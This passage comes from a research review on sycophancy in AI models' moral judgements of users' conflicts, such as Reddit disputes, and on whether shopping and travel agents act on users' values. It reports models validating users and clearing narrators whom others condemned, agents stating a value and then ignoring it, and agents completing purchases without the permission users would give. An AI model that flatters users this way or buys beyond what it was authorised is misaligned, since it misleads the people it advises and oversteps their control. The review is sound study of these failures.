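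For everyday advice and harmful actions, the rates count only replies that took an explicit position. A typical model took one on about 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements (22%), and 47% of those replies endorsed the action. It therefore openly endorsed the action in roughly 10% of its replies to harmful statements. That is much less alarming than 47%, although Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

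Another weakness of the Reddit figure is that the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had condemned, so a model with different moral standards could disagree with the forum only in the writer's favour. When people are divided, some models judge the narrator more harshly than people do. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 131 Reddit disputes on which human opinion was evenly balanced. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick tended to blame the narrator, but Qwen3 did not. The tendency was slight in GPT-4o, which averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are), compared with 3 for people. The question referred to "the author" rather than the user, so the models may have treated the narrator as a stranger.

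### Both sides of one conflict

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by many of the same researchers, tested 11 models on 1,591 conflicts. Each conflict came from a Reddit post whose writer the forum had judged not to be in the wrong. GPT-4o then retold the story from the point of view of the person who had behaved badly. The models received the two versions separately and answered only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

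On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in only 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. A model that does this would tell the user that the insult was justified, then tell the brother that he didn't deserve it.

A model that clears both narrators is inconsistent, but not necessarily sycophantic. A model that ignored the stories and answered "not in the wrong" at random 70% of the time would clear both narrators in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of conflicts and condemn both in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Researchers should count the conflicts where both are condemned too, because a model that always took the narrator's side would never produce them. Even a careful reader might clear both narrators, since each story may leave out what its narrator did wrong.

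Models can also please users without giving a verdict. On requests for everyday advice, they validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. They accepted the user's description of the situation in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people. This can mean taking the user's side on a moral question, as when a reply discusses how to cope with having "a murderer in the family" without questioning that description.

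Models may be less likely to simply agree with the user if they reason in writing before answering. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short student project, found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, sided with both narrators less often.

### The same story from a stranger

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, first asked seven models to comment on the narrator's actions in 200 Reddit posts, and took the majority view from five differently worded requests. They then sent each post, with its wording unchanged, as though the user had written it. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

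| Model | Judged a stranger to be in the wrong | Share of those judgements withheld from the user | Told the user they were in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |

The models very rarely did the opposite. Claude never condemned someone as the user after clearing them as a stranger, and Llama did so once in 25 cases, so random variation between answers cannot explain the pattern. The results also suggest that Liu and colleagues found models harsh towards narrators because the models were judging someone other than the user.

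A difference in the prompts may exaggerate the effect. The researchers asked the models to evaluate the stranger, but sent the user's post without any instruction. Some models may have left out criticism because nobody explicitly asked for it, although people usually post on this forum to get a verdict.

Li and colleagues then told the models how the user had been feeling, either in background instructions or in an earlier user message. Most models became more sycophantic, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Emotional information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rate by 17 to 25 percentage points on the Reddit conflicts. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone he disliked at college, hides this from the court and pushes the other jurors towards a conviction. One model had called this highly unethical, but when the user was described as sad, it replied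 that it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

That reply avoids a judgement rather than approving, and emotional information often led models to do this. Unlike the irrelevant stories that Shaw and colleagues placed before moral questions, a user's distress is a good reason to phrase criticism gently. But the study scored a reply's position, not its tone, so a gentle reply that still made the criticism would not have counted as sycophantic.

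### How far an opinion should move a judgement

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it may be reasoning well. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable changes from sycophantic ones. They asked models for the probability of a claim X before and after a new fact E, and for the probability of E if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should reach:

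P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

In an invented example, X is the claim that the user's outburst at the brother was acceptable, and the model starts at 40%. It then learns that the brother had been taunting the user about animals all evening. The model gives this fact a probability of 0.6 if the outburst was acceptable and 0.3 if it was not, so it should reach 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) = 57%. These are its actual answers:

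| What the model learns | Probability it gives that the outburst was acceptable |
|---|---|
| The brother's taunts | 55% |
| The taunts, and that someone else thinks the outburst was acceptable | 62% |
| The taunts, and that the user thinks the outburst was acceptable | 80% |

Anyone's opinion might carry some information, so the comparison with another person's opinion matters most. The model moves 18 points further when the opinion is the user's than when it is someone else's, and Atwell and colleagues count this extra movement as sycophancy. They also measure the distance from the Bayesian answer, which grows here from 2 points to 23.

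The researchers found sycophantic shifts when models judged the morality of actions, predicted how conversations would end, or judged what a culture would accept. The user's opinion usually made answers less consistent with Bayes' rule in models that react too strongly to evidence, but it could accidentally bring an answer closer to the right figure in models that react too weakly.

The method needs no agreed moral answer, so it suits questions that divide people. But a user who was present may know more than an outsider, so giving the user's opinion some extra weight can be reasonable. A model can also start from an absurd belief and still update it perfectly. If the question is whether this particular user would find a photograph cruel, the user's opinion should decide the answer, and comparing it with someone else's would not help.

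Models do not accept every moral view they are given. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for positions at different distances from their own. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards positions one or two points away, but only 7–24% of the way towards positions four or more points away. Older or smaller models began to resist at a distance of about 2 to 4 points, and newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4 to 5 points. One older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, adopted distant positions more readily.

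Models also gave more weight to a position presented as their own earlier answer. In group discussions between copies of the same model, the more capable models tended to keep their position if one of the other three copies agreed with them, but gave way when all three disagreed.

A small change of view on a hard dilemma may be reasonable. But a model's resistance to views far from its own gives users limited protection from flattery, because "slightly wrong" and "acceptable" are only a point or two apart. A shift that small could be enough for the model to approve of a user insulting a brother, without endorsing cruelty.

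*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) includes examples of written reasoning in which some models answer a moral question by deferring to the user's stated preference, treating the choice as a matter of giving the user what they want. That would be sound reasoning for a personal filter, but in advice about how to treat someone else it leaves out the other person.

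### What the model knows about the user

Most tests of sycophancy use a single message from an unknown user, but assistants can often draw on a long history with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, mostly about ordinary matters such as coursework, food and travel.

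The researchers then gave five models ten Reddit conflicts in which the forum had condemned the writer, rewritten so that any student could plausibly have asked about them. The models answered without any history, with a student's chats, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the user drawn from those chats. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The changes are in percentage points:

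| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with the chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate therefore rose from the lowest in the group to about 75%. Adding the changes to the first column gives only approximate totals, because the changes come from a regression that also controlled for the students' gender and politics and for how well a model understood the students.

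The personal details may not be the main cause of the sycophancy. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the details. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that changing the instruction greatly altered how models used remembered preferences. Even unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's results are the least reliable because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' chats that made it produce nonsense.

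GPT-5.1 shows that a model can use a history without becoming more agreeable. But it was sometimes sycophantic even without a history, failing to suggest any wrongdoing in 41% of its replies.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's political outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each inferred the students' politics from their chats. The students rated Claude's description at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%.

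The students then read explanations of a possible government policy on topics such as abortion and taxes, which the model had written with and without access to their chats. They rated how closely each explanation matched their views, from 1 to 4. Access to the chats made no significant difference on average. The explanations mirrored students' views more closely only where the model had understood their politics. A very accurate understanding raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with inferring nothing.

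This result could count as a success or a failure. A model that works out a user's politics and suggests a policy the user would like has inferred an unstated preference, which is what a feed filter needs to do. But someone who asked for an explanation of healthcare policy might not realise that the model had chosen a policy to suit them. An assistant could avoid this problem by telling the user why it chose that policy and offering an alternative.

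### Apps and direct access

Researchers usually send prompts straight to a model through a programming interface (API), while most people use an app, which can add hidden instructions, safety checks and memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared API and app access for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study used 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing stories from the *ELEPHANT* tests, with a new conversation for every prompt.

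The apps were generally more sycophantic. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, which would raise a rate of 10% to 46%, or a rate of 50% to 88%. Apps may encourage a warm manner, and Klem and Peters cite evidence that making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic.

DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but in only 43% through its app. The API figure is higher than that of any model in the original *ELEPHANT* study, including an earlier DeepSeek model at 65%, so newer models are not always less sycophantic. A company that builds a filter or adviser on a model should test the finished product, because the model's age and its behaviour in another app don't reliably predict how sycophantic the product will be.

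### Why users may not object

Cheng and colleagues tested what sycophantic advice does to people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the last, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to do one or the other. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between supportive and critical replies:

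| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warmer or more machine-like tone did not change these effects. People trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

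The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones, with no neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise. The study measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they later made up with anyone.

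Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has judged well. It was also a poor guide to accuracy when students in Wang and colleagues' study corrected their own filters.

Training may reinforce the problem, because developers often train models on people's choices between two replies. The *ELEPHANT* study examined three collections of such choices and found that 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training could magnify this small difference by repeatedly rewarding validation.

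### Remedies

Simple instructions have mixed effects. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, telling GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate made it more validating. On posts whose writers were in the wrong, its validation rate rose from 76 to 92 points above the human rate. Retelling the user's story in the third person lowered the gap to 32 points, but GPT-4o still cleared both narrators of wrongdoing in 35% of conflicts, compared with 40% before.

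Training has produced larger improvements. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a sycophantic model neglects the other people affected by its advice. For each conflict, the model names those people and keeps the three most relevant. It then writes ten replies, some from the other people's points of view. A fixed copy of the model predicts whether the user and each of the others would find each reply acceptable. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone would accept to those that anyone would reject. In the example of the insult at the family gathering, the model would learn to avoid replies that either the brother or his children would reject, even if the user would accept them.

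| Sycophantic response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Cleared a writer whom Reddit users had condemned | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both narrators of one conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The researchers trained four small models, and examples generated by one of them also improved a model four times its size. However, the main model they trained also wrongly blamed more of the writers whom Reddit users had cleared. The method also relies on the model's predictions of what other people would accept, which may rest on stereotypes. Training a model to stay neutral was not a good substitute. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model responded that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

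Giving everyone affected a veto makes sense when an assistant gives advice, but it would ruin a personal filter. The hunter would presumably object to the user hiding his photograph, even though the user is entitled to hide it. An assistant that does both jobs has to recognise whether the user wants their own standards applied or an independent opinion, and ask if the request is unclear.

Atwell and colleagues instead trained models to give answers consistent with Bayes' rule, which reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating. This avoids teaching a model to disregard users altogether. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of that danger, based on preliminary experiments that changed models' internal activity. Users often supply facts as well as opinions. For example, if the user adds that the brother's children had already left the room, the assistant should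 take that into account.

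## Do agents act on the preferences they recognise?

An agent that books or buys something makes a decision that an assistant giving advice would leave to the user. Suppose the user who objects to cruelty to animals asks an agent to arrange a memorable day with elephants in Chiang Mai. The agent has to remember the objection, recognise that it applies to elephant rides, find out which tours include them, prefer a tour without them, and book that tour. If it got each step right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

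An agent that correctly labels the ride as cruel may still book it, because other considerations affect the choice. The user asked for elephants, and an "elephant adventure ride" matches the wording of that request better than a forest sanctuary does. The ride may also be cheaper, have better ratings and appear at the top of the page.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance agents lose at different stages. Its 480 tasks used a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. One task was to estimate a journey time, which depended on whether the user drove or cycled. The ten invented users each had 12 preferences, none chosen to test morality.

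| What the agent knew about the user | Success: Gemini 3 Pro | Success: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task required | 83% | 71% |
| All the user's preferences | 68% | 51% |
| Records of past browsing | 16% | 13% |
| Nothing | 8% | 9% |

Inferring the preference was the hardest part, but Gemini still failed 17% of the tasks when it was given exactly the information it needed. Its success rate fell by another 15 percentage points when it had to pick that information out of a full profile. When Gemini worked from past browsing, a judging model rated its behaviour as fitting the user's preference in 28% of runs, but its success rate was only 16%. So in some runs the agent inferred the preference correctly but failed the task because it made mistakes on the website.

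An agent can also fail to use information it already has. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), researchers could tell from a model's activations which of its possible actions had a higher expected payoff, but the model did not reliably choose that action. The finding is about payoffs, so it is only an analogy for moral preferences.

### Agents with a stated value

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's values change what agents do on the web. They built copies of six websites, including Amazon, Yelp and Airbnb, and set 14 tasks, such as buying milk, choosing a restaurant and booking a flight. The agents were OpenAI's Operator and three others that ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

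In most runs, the instructions described a 30-year-old user called Sarah and gave her one value or preference, with a definition. The six values were universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The six preferences were more specific: cost savings, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health and local businesses. In the other runs, the agents received only the task. The researchers analysed the 427 runs that reached the final page, about 76% of the total.

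Stating a value often changed the outcome. Agents chose organic products for universalism, which includes protecting nature, and family-owned businesses for tradition. The route to the outcome changed as well. To compare two runs, the researchers counted the pairs of consecutive actions in each and took the cosine between the counts. For example, a run of "search, filter, select" has two pairs, and a run of "search, filter, scroll, select" has three. They share one pair, so

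similarity = 1 / √(2 × 3) ≈ 0.41

Runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for runs with different ones. The difference was statistically significant, though even runs with the same value had little in common.

In other runs, the agent mentioned the value but did not act on it. An agent choosing a café for someone who valued tradition wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established places, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Other agents wrote about the environment and then chose an item because of its discount. When Sarah valued frugality, agents buying headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when similar pairs without a badge cost less.

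The vegan preference was the closest to a moral one, because its definition mentioned cruelty to animals and their exploitation. In one run, an agent looking for a café found a customer review containing the word "vegetarian" and took it as a sign that the café might have vegan options. Vegetarian food can contain eggs and milk, so the review wasn't good evidence that the café would suit a vegan.

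These examples do not prove that the agents understood the value and then ignored it. The agents had instructions to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value, so an agent might have mentioned tradition only to comply. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also point out that written reasoning may not reveal everything behind a choice.

Six of the tasks had promotional badges, such as "best seller" or a discount label. Agents took fewer steps on these tasks. The figures below are for runs with a stated value:

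| Agent | Average steps without badges | Average steps with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Operator | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The difference was not statistically significant for Operator. The comparison is also between different tasks, some of which need fewer steps than others. The researchers controlled for task type, but showing the same page with and without badges would have been a cleaner test.

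Runs that followed the stated value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it. The researchers suggest that longer deliberation may help agents follow a value. The relationship is weaker than the paper implies, however. The paper reports that the outcome explains 13% of the variation in steps (η² = 0.13), but its own test statistic implies a much smaller figure:

η² = (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424) ≈ 0.03

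### What agents choose by default

When the instructions included no value or preference, agents tended to choose cheap and popular products. With the options ranked from cheapest to most expensive, their choices averaged the 28th percentile for milk, the 9th for headphones and the 42nd for shoes. They often cited affordability in their written reasons, and they relied on ratings when price was not enough to choose between products.

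Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret this as a default towards frugality and conformity, but the evidence is limited. Only 55 runs had no stated value, and they were spread over 14 tasks and four agents, so each price figure comes from about four purchases. The websites may also have contributed, because the model that ranked the products on each page was prompted to consider price and value, which could have put cheaper items near the top. Inexpensive milk is also a sensible guess when someone has asked only for milk.

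Larger studies confirm that the way a shop presents its products affects agents' choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that changes to the shopping page shifted decisions substantially and predictably. According to MIT Media Lab, the study tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments, and product order, prices, ratings and persuasive messages all had strong effects. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the effect of a product's position varied between models, and it advises buyers to state their preferences in the prompt.

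Agents do not always favour cheap options. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on flight booking, and 15 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. Personal information can also lead an agent to recommend a more expensive option. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an agent with access to a user's inbox found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would pay more, and recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available.

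### Booking a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when nobody mentions an ethical concern. Its benchmark, TAC (Travel Agent Compassion), has 13 scenarios in which a user enthusiastically asks for an experience at a holiday destination. The agent can search a list of six to eight options, read the details, check availability and buy tickets. At least one option (for example, an elephant ride, a marine park or a horse-drawn carriage) exploits animals, and at least one does not.

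The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request most closely. In Seville, for example, the user wants an "authentic Sevillano cultural spectacle". Two of the seven options are harmful: a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. The others include a flamenco show and a cathedral tour.

Each scenario had four versions: the original, one with different prices, one with different ratings and one with the list reversed. This reduced the chance that price, rating or position would explain the results. Each of the ten models completed every version three times, for 156 runs per model. A run counted towards a model's welfare rate if the agent bought a harmless option or refused to buy anything.

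The researchers then changed the company that the agent worked for. In the standard test, it was part of a neutral booking system. In the other test, it worked for an ethical travel company that favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved and passed over the rest. These are the results for six of the models, some of them calculated from the published gains:

| Model | Welfare rate: neutral company | Welfare rate: ethical company |
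|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 88–96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19% | 88–96% |

The company's values raised the welfare rate for all ten models, by 17 to 77 percentage points, averaging 48. Most models could evidently tell which experiences harmed animals but seldom used that knowledge until the company's values made it relevant. However, a company policy of avoiding harmful experiences is close to an instruction, so the increase mainly shows that models can follow a stated value. Even with that policy, GPT-4.1 booked a harmful option in nearly half of its runs.

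An agent choosing at random would have a welfare rate of 65%, the average share of harmless options. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, only equalled this rate, but it did not necessarily choose at random. An agent that always bought the closest match would score 0%, because the closest match was always harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 must therefore often have chosen on some other basis, plausibly concern for animals.

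The results for individual scenarios also look far from random. Averaged over the models, the welfare rate was 83% when the harmful option was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but 2% for camel rides in Morocco and 1% for a marine park in Orlando. Agents tended to avoid an activity more when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. The rank correlation was 0.58, a rough estimate from only 13 scenarios.

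### Whose values the benchmark tests

One reading of TAC is that the agents failed to infer an animal lover's unstated preference, even though they had the knowledge they needed. Someone excited about seeing elephants may well be fond of them, and might be upset to learn later that the ride harmed the animals. A thoughtful human travel agent could mention the harm before booking.

This reading is more convincing for some requests than for others. Wanting to see elephants or dolphins is weak evidence of caring about them, but asking for a cultural spectacle in Seville doesn't indicate the user's views on animals, and the user may even have had the bullfight in mind.

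The other reading is that the agents respected a request that contained no preference about welfare, and that the benchmark tests the agents' own values. The right answer in a scenario is the same for every user, because it comes from the researchers' classification of the options and not from anything known about the user. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* summarises the study on the forum LessWrong, where several commenters argued that an agent should follow its user's wishes. One suggested that a company unwilling to sell bullfight tickets should say openly that it had left them out. Someone replying for the benchmark's team said that AI should be aligned to all sentient beings, including animals.

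That reply supports the second reading, and so does the test's design. The users in TAC never express an objection, so the test cannot show that an agent recognised one and then ignored it. Whether an agent should protect animals regardless of its user's views is a serious but separate question. Brazilek and colleagues accept that a low score could reflect a close fit to the request as well as a disregard for welfare.

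To decide between the readings, researchers need to know what people who make such requests want. Suppose 100 people ask for a day with elephants, and 30 of them would object to a ride and want a sanctuary, while the other 70 want a ride.

| What the agent books | Welfare rate | Users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| The ride for everyone | 0% | 70% |
| The sanctuary for everyone | 100% | 30% |
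| Whichever each user wants | 30% | 100% |

If 30 of 100 users would object to the ride, an agent that served every user perfectly would have a welfare rate of only 30%. If 95 would object, the same agent would score 95%, so a low score would be good evidence that an agent was failing its users.

A suitable study would recruit people planning such trips and have them choose from the same options before and after learning how each one treats the animals. It would also ask whether they would object if an agent had booked the harmful option without telling them. Past bookings would not be enough, because they don't show why people made their choices. Brazilek and colleagues cite research in which tourists expressed concern for animals in surveys but still chose harmful attractions. Some of those tourists may not have known about the harm, and others may have cared more about the experience.

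Researchers could then give agents the same request from users with different histories. If one user regularly buys cruelty-free products and another often goes to rodeos, an agent that infers preferences well should book different trips for them, or ask what they prefer. Brazilek and colleagues suggest a version of their test that includes a description of the user. They also plan to find out what human travel agents would book, though even competent professionals might misjudge what a traveller wants.

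### When an agent may buy without asking

The booking systems in TAC let the agent buy without asking follow-up questions, which many users would not allow. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

Shimizu and colleagues tested what agents do when a product seems to suit the user. They started with a favourable offer and changed one thing at a time, for example by removing information about a shoe's fit or making the sale final. Fifteen annotators, including two of the researchers, acted as the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. The 16 models often bought when the annotators would not have allowed it. Some recognised and reported that information needed to judge the product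 was missing, but bought it anyway.

The annotators set different limits, but a simple program could learn them. Given 30 to 40 of a person's decisions, it predicted their others with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. What it learned about clothes did not help it predict decisions about hotels. An agent shopping for someone who avoids leather therefore needs to know both which boots the person would accept and whether to buy a pair if the listing does not name the material.

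### How real users judge an agent

None of the 2026 studies discussed here had people check whether an agent's actual purchases matched their ethical commitments. The closest evidence is people's judgements of advice or of an agent's description of their views.

In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their Schwartz values and then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. For each dilemma, the researchers identified which of two competing values mattered more to the person and which decision that value favoured. Three AI advisers then gave different replies:

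| Adviser's decision | Adviser's reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured by the person's values | The person's preferred value | About 31% |
| Favoured by the person's values | The competing value | About 29% |
| The opposite | The person's preferred value | 40% |

People most often wanted advice from the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision. They may have liked hearing another view, or their real decision may have differed from the one the researchers derived from the questionnaire. When people considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. They were also more cautious when the adviser had more control, choosing no adviser in 12% of choices when the task was to give advice and 38% when it was to act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so nobody experienced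 the consequences of delegating.

Matching someone's choices exactly is harder than matching their general intentions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, then gave agents descriptions of those people and the same tasks. The agents closely matched their human counterparts on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. Many of the agents' choices might still have suited the shoppers, since a large shop sells many similar products.

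User satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of filters and advice, and it can also be misleading for agents. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped build agents that represented their views on household energy. They corrected the agents' descriptions of them and tried the agents on a few questions. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

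Fell then gave the participants and their agents new questions and found mixed agreement. The agents always took a side, while participants were sometimes neutral, and the agents' answers were more alike than the participants'. One participant worried that a proposal might leave a sick child without heating, but their agent supported the proposal as long as it had safeguards. The participants had not seen these comparisons when they rated their agents. Fell thinks that helping to build an agent can make people trust it too much, partly because they see it improve on the questions they have corrected. Some participants also changed their views after reading the agent's answer, so a fair test should record what users want before they see the agent's choice.
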